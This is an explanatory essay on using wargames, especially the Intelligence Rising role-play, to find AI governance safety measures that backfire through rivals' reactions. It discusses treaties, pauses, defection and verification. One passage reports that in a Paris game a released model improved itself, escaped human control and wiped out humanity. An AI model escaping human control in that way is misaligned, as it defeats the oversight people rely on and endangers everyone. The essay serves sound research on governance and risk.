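# Wargames and scenario exercises as a way to find backfire in AI governance strategy

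## What backfire means and which exercises look for it

Wargames and scenario exercises help people work out how others may respond to a decision before anyone makes it. The modern wargame began in Prussia in the 1820s as a training tool for army officers, and businesses, emergency services and universities now use adapted versions. Since at least 2017, researchers have also applied the method to AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In a typical game, participants play governments and AI companies that compete to build more powerful systems and bargain over limits. Such a game can reveal measures that make the danger worse because of how others respond to them.

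A *safety move* is an action meant to reduce risk from AI, such as a pause in training, a treaty, a restriction on releasing a model, a public warning or a regulation. Other governments and companies will respond according to their own interests. They may speed up to exploit a competitor's delay, sign the treaty and cheat, attack a data centre, or shift the work to a country with looser rules. *Backfire* occurs when reactions like these leave total risk higher than it would have been without the move.

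Many safety measures fail or do harm without backfiring. Suppose a country orders its companies to pause the training of their largest models. If the companies quietly ignore the order, the pause has failed, and risk stays roughly where it was. If they obey, and the pause delays a model that would have helped defenders find security holes in software, risk rises a little as a side effect, without anyone reacting to the pause. Backfire requires someone else to respond to the pause in a way that raises risk. For instance, a foreign company might see the pause and double its spending to overtake the firms that stopped. If it would have doubled its spending anyway, the pause did not cause the extra risk.

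An engineer can estimate the side effect from facts about software alone. An analyst estimating the reaction has to know what the foreign company believes about the pause, what it wants and what it expects to get away with. Exercises with human players are one way to explore those questions.

### Adding up the reactions

A simple sum puts the direct effect and the reactions together:

net change in risk = direct effect + (p₁ × e₁) + (p₂ × e₂) + …

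The direct effect includes any side effects. Each p is the probability that the move causes a particular reaction, and each e is how much that reaction raises or lowers risk. The move backfires when the reactions push the total above zero. If the direct effect is already harmful, the move was a bad idea even without any reactions.

A policy can make matters worse on average even if it will probably help. In an invented example, a pause directly lowers risk by 10 points but has a 40% chance of letting a less careful rival take the lead, which would add 30 points. The net change is −10 + (0.4 × 30) = +2, so the pause raises risk slightly on average. Yet there is a 60% chance that the rival does not take the lead and risk falls by 10 points, and a 40% chance that risk ends up 20 points higher. A single run of a game can show one of these outcomes but not the average.

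The result also depends on how likely the rival is to take the lead, and the pause breaks even when that chance is one in three. At 30% the net change is −1, so the pause is worth having. A 40% chance makes it +2, which means the pause backfires. The sum should include friendly reactions too. If there were also a 20% chance that a second country joined the pause and removed a further 15 points, the total would fall from +2 to −1. Organisers who look only for hostile reactions will therefore find backfire too often.

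An exercise can reveal an effect that analysts left out of their sum. They may have counted the 10 points and never considered the rival until a player in that role announced a crash programme. But the exercise cannot supply the 40% probability. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), a wargame can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, partly because players make different choices even when they face the same situation. Repeating the game with other players or starting conditions gives firmer conclusions. But if the rival takes the lead in four games out of ten, the 40% still describes only the players and rules that the organisers chose. The 30 points usually depend on the organisers too, because somebody running the game decides how much damage a reaction does.

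The probability of a surprising move has to be estimated from outside the game. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, recommends checking the move against the opponent's doctrine and past behaviour, or putting it to a broader sample of experts. It cites a series of games that RAND, an American research organisation, ran on the defence of the Baltic states. RAND first compared results across different players and conditions, and more detailed studies of particular military capabilities followed.

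There is some evidence that role-play does better than this caution suggests. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on forecasting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Both experts and novices did badly when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles of the parties and dealt with one another, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. That is a reason to give more weight to a reaction from a game than to one somebody thought of alone. But the comparison is with unaided guessing, and the researchers could score the forecasts because they knew what the real parties had decided, which nobody knows for a race to build advanced AI.

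### The formats, from an hour to a week

Strictly, a wargame is an exercise in which people play opposing actors and each decision changes the situation the others face, though people also use the word more loosely. A *facilitator* runs the exercise, presents events and often decides outcomes. *Adjudication* is deciding what follows from the players' actions, whether by rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement. An *inject* is a piece of news or an event that the organisers introduce during the exercise, such as a leaked memo or a cyberattack.

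*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) orders the main formats by the time they take to prepare and play. The quickest is the *decision game*, which lasts an hour or two and works almost as well over video. The organisers give participants a prompt, ask what they would do, and then question them about their reasons. Often nobody adjudicates, because the answers don't affect how the scenario unfolds. A decision game is therefore a quick way to collect many people's first response to a pause, but the organisers learn little from it about how anyone would react to that response.

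A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion, usually a few hours long, in which participants decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. One facilitator can often run it. Tabletop exercises differ considerably in what they can reveal about backfire. Some organisers split participants into opposing teams, as in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between states and technology companies. Others put everyone on the same side and introduce new events, called injects, so any hostile reaction to a safety move comes from the organisers' script. The UK Ministry of Defence makes a similar distinction when it defines a seminar game as an argument-based discussion in which experts make decisions and then face the consequences. Its definition excludes a structured talk about a scenario with no adversary and no consequences.

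In a *matrix game*, a player who proposes an action must give several specific arguments for why it would succeed. The other players may offer counter-arguments, and after a short discussion an umpire decides the result. A player who proposes a treaty on AI training would have to say why inspectors could detect a breach, and another player could explain how to hide one. The game therefore leaves a record of each reaction and the reasoning behind it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term differently, for games in which the adjudicator scores actions on a matrix according to the resources each side has or commits.

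The *multi-day wargame* is the most expensive format. Play may last more than a week and planning a year or longer, and the organisers need note-takers and a "white cell", a group whose only job is to adjudicate. A smaller recent example from the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* is Crisis 2030, which the lab ran over two days in 2025. Thirty people from government, industry and academia formed four teams, representing the US, European and Russian governments and private companies, and dealt with an international crisis. More playing time lets one reaction provoke another, which is how many backfires would work in practice, but few organisers can afford to run a week-long game ten times. The UK Ministry of Defence, drawing on American experience, advises that most wargames should be cheap, frequent and small.

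A *written scenario* falls outside this ordering because it has no players. An author or small group writes a detailed account of how events might unfold, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*. In *scenario planning*, planners write several plausible futures and check how one strategy fares in each. Herman Kahn pioneered the approach at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it famous by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. A written scenario can follow a chain of reactions for years and in more detail than any game, but all the reactions come from its authors.

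### Four purposes for a policy game

Organisers can run the same format for different purposes. Elizabeth Bartels, who studies the design of policy games, distinguished four purposes in a 2020 review that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A *system exploration* game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. An *alternative conditions* game varies the circumstances in which players decide, to see what difference that makes. Organisers use an *innovation* game to develop options that break with current practice, and an *evaluation* game to judge what participants do against some standard.

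All four types of game could help in studying the pause. Exploration might uncover the rival's crash programme. An innovation game could produce a version of the pause that provokes the rival less, perhaps one that begins only when both sides have stopped. In an evaluation game, the organisers might grade officials on whether they consulted allies before announcing the pause. Only the alternative conditions game directly matches the definition of backfire, which compares a world with the safety move to a world without it. A group that plays the pause once and sees the rival race ahead has not seen what the rival would have done without the pause.

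The organisers' starting question also matters. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrower ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Many AI games are mainly for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising this way, but add that it is also useful for exploring possible futures because players have so much freedom of action.

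### Schelling's case for human opponents, and Levine's doubts

The best-known argument for assembling players, instead of having one author write down a rival's reactions, comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence and later won the Nobel prize. In a 1987 essay, which the blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, Schelling argued that games can add something to ordinary analysis because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling called this an impossibility theorem. A second person, with other information and other aims, can supply some of the missing items. Schelling granted that games also motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest, but thought these benefits did not show that a game can yield anything ordinary analysis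 could not.

Schelling thought this required at least two groups that decide separately and cannot hear each other's planning. Misunderstanding, bluff and intimidation can then arise between them on their own. In a passage reproduced by A Horse of Peas (2007), a blog on crisis gaming, Schelling compared the planner to someone who has hidden a face in a picture. The artist knows where the face is, so he cannot judge how hard it is to find and has to show the picture to somebody else. The drafter of a treaty is in the same position, because an inspection clause that seems reassuring to its author may look to the other government like a licence to spy.

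Military history offers some support. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit used games to work out how a submarine might best attack a convoy at night. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the games led the unit to suspect, correctly, that German submarines were slipping in among the supply ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. The American admiral Chester Nimitz said in 1950 that officers had played out the war with Japan so often beforehand that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. Nimitz meant this as praise, but it also shows that a very large number of games, with many different players, still missed something important. Models can also help with a narrow imagination. Conversable Economist points out that even a basic model of supply and demand forces its user to consider causes they might not otherwise have thought of.

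Robert Levine was more sceptical. Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), in *Crisis games 27 years later*, republished their 1964 argument about such games, which had circulated as drafts in RAND's internal mail. The Cold War was a favourable case for the method because, as A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) notes, two adversaries mattered far more than any other state, and confrontations were often short and sure to involve the top decision-makers. A race to build AI involves companies as well as governments and lasts much longer, so Levine's objections apply to it at least as strongly.

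One of them, according to the summary by A Horse of Peas, is that playing through a scenario makes it feel likely. The players have spent an afternoon playing out one future and have no comparable memory of the others, so they overestimate p in the sum.

Levine also complained of "ersatz history", because the game starts from events that have not happened, and "ersatz people", because the players do not share the characteristics of the leaders they represent. William Jones, the third party to the exchange, replied to the first complaint that a designer can begin from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, because quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. Jones did not claim this was perfect, only that the alternatives inspired less confidence. This reply only partly applies to AI. Rivalry between the United States and China is a safe enough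 starting point, but the equipment is the main uncertainty in an AI game. A designer who decides how capable the systems are, and how fast they improve, determines much of what the players will fear. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games for senior officials at MIT, similarly wrote in 1984, in a passage quoted in A Horse of Peas, that the controlling prediction in a game is the opening situation, and that the designer makes this prediction before play begins.

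Levine's remaining objection was that if organisers word a result so that it can pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a good chance that readers will take it as one. Schelling's theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it is about which possibilities come to light, not how likely they are. For example, "the pause led the rival to accelerate" may accurately record what three people decided one afternoon, but a minister who reads it in a briefing can easily take it for a finding about the real rival.

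## How a game turns a safety move into a reaction

When a player responds to a pause by racing ahead, the player's judgement is only part of the cause. The rules determine what each team can see, what it can do and what it gains from each action, and the facilitator decides whether the attempt succeeds. Intelligence Rising is a good game for separating these influences because its designers have described both its loose early form and its stricter later ones.

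### From free play to fixed rules

The game began in July 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two others role-played the future of AI. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, an account of the game's history, the session "did not end well".

For the next two years the sessions had almost no rules. Players usually chose their own roles, from heads of government to weapons makers, and could attempt anything. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. The facilitator decided what followed, sometimes with a random number generator, so what happened to a treaty, for example, depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. The games also varied so much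 that the designers struggled to find patterns across them.

In September 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop in Oxford and produced the first structured version, with fixed teams, numerical resources and a set path of AI research. A second workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, they began testing an online version that April. It added conditions for winning and for everyone losing, and it simplified the research path. In 2022 in-person play resumed, and the team set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to run the game. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on research on governing the most advanced models. The charity now works on other subjects too. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes a June 2026 session where the charity, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency presented Science 2030, a role-play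 about the next five years of AI in science.

The rules below come mainly from the online version. Facilitators also used it in person, with players following the game on laptops and phones.

### One turn, from bargaining to the facilitator's account

Two of the four teams play states and two play technology companies. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, lists the teams as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A team usually has two or three members. In the 2019 version, each team had two named roles, such as a president and a defence secretary, or a chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the organisers add another company if more people turn up.

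Giving companies their own teams allows reactions that a game between two countries would miss. A government can sign a treaty that its own company dislikes, and the company can then hide its research from its government as well as from foreigners.

A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. It opens with negotiation, in which teams talk privately and can promise whatever they like. Online, teams negotiate through many video chats and private messages at once, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the whole story harder to follow than in person. They also found online players more distracted and less inventive.

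Each team then commits to two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers, the game's "talent", will work on. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or hiring away its staff. A government that uses one action to propose a treaty and the other to arrange inspections can take no other policy action for two simulated years, and its rivals know this.

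Each team must make at least one of its two actions public, but it may keep the other secret and may also hide its research. Avin and colleagues designed the structured game partly to explore how actors respond when they suspect others of secret research. Teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen that turn. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, tells each team privately how its secret actions went, and announces publicly how the world has changed. A team learns another team's secret only if it spies successfully, the other team reveals the secret, or the facilitator lets it leak.

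That public account can include reactions that no player chose. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The block was a competitive move, but the moderator would also judge the effects of a chip restriction meant for safety. Anyone reading the record of such a game has to check whether the Chinese players threatened Taiwan or the moderator inferred that China would.

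### What the teams stand to gain or lose

The *technology tree* is a chart of AI advances in which each advance unlocks the next. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has four levels, and the fourth leads to *radically transformative AI*, the most advanced technology in the game, which comes in two forms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are a large collection of specialised systems that together could do much the same work.

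Advances on the tree bring immediate benefits. On the sample cards in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a general language model gives its owner one more unit of talent, a product built on it adds a point of budget, and a capability called automated propaganda adds a point of *soft power*. Teams use soft power to shape opinion, attract researchers and pass laws, *hard power* for military action, and *cyber power* for hacking and defending against it. Budget pays for hiring and for strengthening the other powers. A company that halts its research therefore loses its place on the tree and, each turn, forgoes points it could have used to hire, lobby or protect itself. This gives even a cautious player a reason to want the halt to end.

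The game also keeps one score for *global stability*. It grew out of "world chaos", the 2019 version's catch-all for wider harm from AI, including hype that distracts governments from inequality or climate change. The online version adds "concerns", which are predefined harms from AI products that teams can use actions to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early.

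A team wins if it leads the next-highest team by three points in budget or one of the powers for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures. The slides list no joint victory, so teams don't win by keeping a treaty, even if it keeps the world safe until the last turn.

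The three-point rule can also make a safety move look threatening. Suppose a state stops its AI research and uses the spare effort to raise its cyber power from 4 to 6, while everyone else has 3. Its rivals may have welcomed the halt, but its three-point lead leaves them one turn to bring it down before it wins. A player who attacks then may be responding more to the scoring system than to anything a real government would fear.

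### How many dice must succeed?

To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. Avin and colleagues gave a research project one die for every unit of talent assigned to it. The slides don't specify how many successes an action needs, though that number greatly affects its chance of working.

Each die fails two times in three, so three dice all fail with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. An action that needs only one success therefore works with probability 19/27, or about 70%. If it needs two successes, the probability drops to 7/27, or about 26%.

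| Dice rolled | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

If an action needs only one success, a small secret project has a good chance of succeeding. One researcher working for three turns has the same 70% chance as three researchers working for one. If the action needs two successes in the same turn, a lone researcher can never succeed, and only a sizeable programme poses much threat to a treaty. Two facilitators who read the rule differently could therefore run the same treaty with the same players and leave them with opposite ideas about how dangerous cheating is.

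### A treaty that breaks down: an invented example

The events and numbers in this example are invented. It assumes that one success is enough and that each unit of talent or power provides one die.

In the third turn the American company, which leads on the technology tree, proposes that everyone halt research at levels three and four. After private talks, all four teams sign. They can do this because policy actions are open-ended, so the designers did not have to foresee this treaty. But the rules require each team to assign all its talent every turn, so the American company moves some of its researchers to safety work and the rest to new products and propaganda tools. The treaty thus speeds up the spread of existing AI, but as a side effect of the talent rule rather than as a reaction.

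Outside the game, a halt like this might drive researchers and investors to companies that had not signed, perhaps in countries with looser rules. No team plays those companies, so that reaction appears only if the facilitator introduces it.

In the fourth turn the Chinese company secretly puts three researchers on a level-three technology. This is *defection*, which means breaking an agreement one has joined. The rule on hidden research allows it, and players are tempted because they all decide at the same time, so a company that waits to see whether its rivals are cheating may lose two years to them. After a treaty, a facilitator can also run a secret defection check by privately asking each signatory whether it will comply. The answers show who is cheating before anyone has been caught, but the question may give the idea to a player who had not considered it.

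The three dice give the Chinese company a 70% chance of success that turn. Its researchers are only a number on a sheet, so none of them refuses the work or tells a journalist. Unless the facilitator adds a whistleblower, the other teams have to find the project themselves.

The US government is suspicious, and in the same turn it commits two points of cyber power to spying on the company. The operation has a 56% chance of finding the project, and it succeeds. The government could order only one secret operation that turn, because one of its two actions must be public. If the roll had failed, the team would not have learned whether there was anything to find. A false alarm could destroy a treaty that everyone was keeping, but no dice roll can make spies wrongly report a breach, so it happens in the game only if the facilitator invents one.

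The Americans now know about the breach, but all four teams have already committed their actions for the turn. Unless the facilitator allows an interruption, the Americans can't respond until the fifth turn, when the Chinese company's researchers may roll again at the same time. The company rolls six dice over the two turns and has a 91% chance of at least one success. A real government might act within days of discovering the breach. Two-year turns give the cheater more time and make defection more rewarding than it might otherwise be.

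In the fifth turn, the US team could use soft power to expose the offending Chinese company, or it could release its own company from the treaty. China's government could nationalise the offender, though according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, different facilitators have resolved that action in different ways. The US team chooses a cyberattack on the Chinese company's data centre and commits four points to it, for an 80% chance of success. The attack succeeds, and the facilitator lowers global stability from 3 to 1. In the sixth turn, China retaliates with a blockade, the facilitator takes off another 2 points, and everyone loses.

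The players chose the attack and the blockade, which the powers on their sheets allowed. But the facilitator decided how much each one lowered stability. If each had lowered it by one point, stability would have been 1 and the game would have continued. A single score also doesn't show what kind of danger the world is in, since job losses and a missile strike would both be subtracted from the same 3 points.

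### The final safety roll

Suppose the Americans had released their own company from the treaty instead. With five researchers back on the frontier, it has an 87% chance of an advance each turn, and before long it builds AGI. The facilitator can then roll a die to decide whether the system is safe, and can give better odds to a team that did more safety research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators varied in how they made this decision.

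In an invented version of the roll, the system is safe on a 3 or higher if the company finished its safety research, but only on a 5 or higher if it skipped the research to catch up. The chance of disaster is 33% in the first case and 67% in the second. If the broken treaty made the company hurry, it doubled the chance of disaster, but that doubling comes from the thresholds the facilitator picked. Players who think safety research matters more or less than this can't change the thresholds themselves and can only argue with the facilitator.

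None of the teams in the Paris game had put resources into safety research by the time human-level systems came within reach, and the moderator warned them that disaster was now a matter of time. The game ended in its version of 2027, when one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. TIME reports that the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

One of the early free-form games ended without settling whether its AGI was safe. Its last bulletin, set in 2035, reported that AGI existed and that sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. A safety roll gives players a definite ending, but it leaves out the period when a system is already running and governments disagree about whether to trust it. A state that thought the chance of safety was 25% might attack the system's owner, even if the owner believed it was 75%.

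## What happened to safety moves in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

The largest published record of Intelligence Rising covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues circulated it as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Futures* in 2025. Three of the four authors (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox) ran the games. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, led the exercise in which they pooled what they remembered.

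### How three facilitators pooled their memories

The team had a form for facilitators to fill in after each game. It asked for the main events of the early, middle, late and closing stages, and for a rating of how strongly each of eleven themes featured, such as agreements, military threats and spying. Facilitators completed it for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. That leaves at least 15 or so games with neither document, and some of those took place nearly four years before the study.

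Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their own views. In a joint session, they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and discussed them. None of the questions was about what followed from a safety move, so the findings about treaties and pauses are scattered among remarks on espionage, elections and company behaviour.

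Because the three made their lists separately, they couldn't sway one another during the exercise. But they had designed the game together and shared lessons for years while running it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

The findings are patterns the facilitators recall, mostly without counts. Events happened "often", "in quite a few games" or "in a large minority", and a reader can't tell whether "often" means ten games or thirty. The study does not report the theme ratings from the 17 forms. The facilitators may also remember some endings better than others, since a treaty that collapsed into war in the last ten minutes is easier to recall than one that held without incident. To tell whether a treaty backfired, a reader would also need to know how similar games ended without one, and the facilitators did not set out to make that comparison.

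### Agreements to slow down

Players agreed to slow the development of radically transformative AI, or to develop it jointly, in only a few games. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

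When a treaty has four signatories, at least one party may well break it even if each usually keeps its word. If each has an 80% chance of complying, independently of the others, all four comply with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so about 59% of treaties are breached. The facilitators' finding is a reason to expect treaties to break, but it does not show that most players cheat.

Weak inspection made cheating more attractive. During the secret defection check, facilitators told signatories how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort players had put into verification. Yet players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, which the facilitators regard as the natural response to so much deception.

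Many races led to negotiations near the end of the game, when an advanced system was almost ready. These talks usually failed to satisfy both the United States and China. If the two sides did sign a hurried agreement, someone often defected, and a cyber or military conflict followed in the closing minutes. Games ended best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and then signed a treaty with strict verification.

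Most of these broken agreements look like failures rather than backfires. If a company secretly continues research it would otherwise have done openly, the treaty is useless, but it did not cause the research. A treaty would backfire if, for example, the honest parties stopped while the cheat took the lead, or if the discovery of a breach started a war that open competition would not have started. The conflicts in the closing minutes could fit that description, but players also attacked one another in games without a treaty, and it is unclear from the study whether they did so less often.

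### The Singapore Agreement, from first draft to nuclear strike

The facilitator and several players of one online game published accounts of it that show in much more detail how an agreement broke down. The game had the usual four teams. China's player, who had played before, put large resources into secret cyber operations from the first turn. China rolled badly in the first two rounds, but the investment still brought recurring benefits and eventually a commanding lead in cyber power.

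The American team wanted international cooperation. This began with a pledge that everyone would publish their safety research, and over six simulated years it grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Under the agreement, the United States would stop Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and safety research would be public. During the talks, American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan. The facilitator ruled out further AI negotiations that round unless the crisis eased, and China backed down. The prospect of a treaty helped end the military clash, so not every reaction to a safety move was hostile.

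The agreement had no arbiter and gave governments no assured way to inspect. It also left out companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony. The Americans had expected the treaty to halt frontier AI development, and realized only at the end of the turn that the facilitator would let these companies continue. Alphabet and Tencent spent soft power pressing them to stop, with limited success.

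Another gap appeared when China's player, hurrying to prepare a new version, left out an earlier draft's line committing China to a ban on hacking and the loss of a point of cyber power. The American player signed without noticing. China's player later gave this as an example of being sneaky, but said they had not planned for it to be useful.

China's cyber lead soon threatened to win it the game. The American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which broke the treaty the team had sponsored. Alphabet took advantage of this to research human-level decision-making as well, a step towards AGI. Its player feared that one of the outside companies would reach AGI first, and thought Alphabet was the best company to lead because it had the most talent and the most safety research. The American team did nothing in response, as it had already used both its actions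 for the turn and had only about two minutes to think.

Alphabet's player had wanted to do this research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, and so announced it to everyone. That announcement led to the most violent part of the game. The facilitator later judged that a real company could plausibly have hidden such a project, and that breaking the treaty in public was less realistic.

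China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, committing 3 points of hard power and 7 of cyber power. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said, in a private call, that other countries would condone military force. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, and its attempt to build AGI failed. The United States tried to join a Chinese-led coalition for peaceful AI, but the facilitator gave the proposal little chance of passing under a populist president, and the dice roll failed. The president responded to the Chinese attack with nuclear weapons aimed at Chinese technology companies and cyber forces.

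Those forces were spread out enough for China to keep its advantage. China chose to build CAIS, the collection of specialised AI services, and spent years checking the safety procedures before full deployment. The system turned out to be safe on the final roll of a ten-sided die. China then used the system to establish a worldwide communist government.

The accounts disagree about who broke the treaty. In the facilitator's summary, Alphabet broke it on its own. In the American player's account, the government had already agreed to ignore a breach because it was afraid of China. A study that relied on the facilitator's memory could easily have classified this game as a case of company disloyalty. A policymaker would draw a different lesson from the American player's account, in which a government abandoned its own safety move in response to a rival's growing power.

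It is hard to tell whether the agreement backfired, even with this much detail. China began its cyber build-up before anyone signed, and the outside companies would have continued their research with or without a treaty. But the agreement restrained Alphabet while those companies advanced, which worried Alphabet's player enough to defect. Having a treaty to enforce also made it easier for China to justify attacking an American company than it would have been without one. China's player wrote that the breach gave China moral reasons for the attack that America's partners found hard to question, and that the attack served to contain the United States as well as to stop AGI.

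But the agreement also helped calm the dispute over Taiwan and moved researchers into safety work, which probably improved the odds on the last roll. The game ended with a safe AI system and a single government in charge of the world, after a nuclear strike. Deciding whether total risk went up would require judging how bad each of those outcomes is and how the same players would have behaved without a treaty. The American player also noticed that nothing in the game rewarded cooperation, and wished for a version in which everyone could win together.

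### Careful leaders and frightened rivals

A team could do thorough safety research and still end the game at war. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety work wasted because states that were behind attacked before the leader could deploy its system. These states feared that the leader's power and values would become permanent. In the facilitators' experience, a Chinese victory spread Chinese values and an American one spread Western values, so a guarantee that the system would do what its owner wanted did little to reassure the other side.

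These attacks on careful leaders may not be backfire, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe similar attacks on careless ones. When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, China sometimes responded with violence. In quite a few games, whichever bloc was second in technology attacked the first to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. If players attacked careful and careless leaders alike, the lead itself explains the attacks better than the safety work does, and these wars resulted from a race that would have happened anyway.

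Safety work could still contribute to a bad outcome by taking time. In an invented example, a leader that deploys at once has a one-in-three chance of building a safe system, and another turn of safety research raises this to two in three. The extra turn also gives the runner-up another chance to attack, with probability *p* of success. The leader's chance of a good outcome is then (1 − p) × 2/3 if it waits and 1/3 if it doesn't, so waiting is better if *p* is below 50%. Above 50%, the risk of attack outweighs the benefit of the research, and the delay backfires. The calculation treats a successful attack as just as bad as an unsafe system, which may overstate the harm of some attacks, though the facilitators report that military conflict never improved the end of a game. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of lives and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush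 deployment.

The facilitators came to believe that the best outcomes often require an agreement, made before anyone builds the most advanced systems, that states with opposing forms of government will keep their autonomy. A runner-up that expects to survive under its own government has less reason to attack, even if it still loses the race. The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Over the years they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, which they considered much better than a global catastrophe.

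A guarantee has to bind a state after that state has become strong enough to ignore it. If China promised to let Western countries build their own advanced AI, something would have to stop it from changing its mind once it had the only such system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest technical measures built into the systems, along with outside oversight to confirm that the developers had included them. Rivals would then have to cooperate to an unprecedented degree on their most sensitive national security projects.

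The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy covers. China might leave Western governments in place but refuse to let them develop independent AI systems, so their citizens would depend on AI built around Chinese censorship rules. Existing disputes make agreement harder. The study's examples are China's position on Taiwan, the conflict between the two Koreas and Russia's attempts to annex territory, and it describes governments with such aims as unlikely to promise to give them up.

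The evidence that these guarantees work is mostly indirect. The facilitators saw frightened players attack and inferred that removing the fear would prevent the attack. They do not say how many games included a guarantee or how many of those ended peacefully. Players willing to promise each other autonomy may also have been less likely to fight anyway. The guarantees are still a promising suggestion for redesigning a safety move, because they address the specific reaction that kept recurring in the games.

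### Early laws that lost their backers

Governments in the game sometimes took strong action on AI safety in the first few turns and then moved on to other goals. The facilitators worry that real governments might likewise pass a burst of legislation, become complacent, and return to AI safety only after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to show the danger.

This is plain failure, because the early law's effect can fade without anyone responding to it, and the game then reaches the same situation that most games reached without the law. Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody had dealt with the harms from new AI products or because the United States and China had acted against each other. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance even when companies were automating jobs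 on a large scale or getting close to the most advanced systems.

Elections in the United States made it harder to keep policy consistent. The game holds one every two turns, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling a die, with odds that depend on the economy, unrest and foreign interference. American players sometimes spent their actions purely on winning. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements because the new team dropped the previous strategy, though how much depended on how players portrayed the president. Gruetzemacher told Axios that a new government in Washington can greatly change the race, but that safety can sometimes stay a priority if officials treat it as part of national security.

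A treaty that ends when a new president is elected could do more harm than a law that gradually loses force. A country that slowed its research because it trusted the treaty would be behind when its partner withdrew. It might then race harder and less carefully than if it had never signed, in which case the treaty would have backfired. The facilitators report that trust was lost after such elections and that games ended badly for the world, but they do not trace this sequence of events in any particular game.

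### Companies that asked governments to pay

The companies spent a lot of time persuading both their own government and the rival's that AI safety was important. Some supported the argument with research, occasionally done with a competitor. Meanwhile, they assigned most of their researchers to advancing the technology. As the most advanced systems came within reach, they rushed to do the missing safety work and urged others to contribute researchers too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this behaviour hypocritical.

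If only one company pays for safety research, it falls behind its competitors, so companies in the games tried to persuade governments to pay or to coordinate a shared investment. Public spending can then achieve less than it seems to. If a government adds 3 units of safety research and a company responds by cutting 2 of its own, the total rises by only 1, and the policy has partly failed. It would backfire if the company cut 4, or if it used the savings to build dangerous systems sooner than the additional research could make them safe. The study describes companies trying to shift the cost but does not measure how their own safety work changed after governments agreed to pay. The race itself seems to have caused most of the neglect of safety, since companies had the same reasons to cut corners whether or not anyone had introduced a safety policy.

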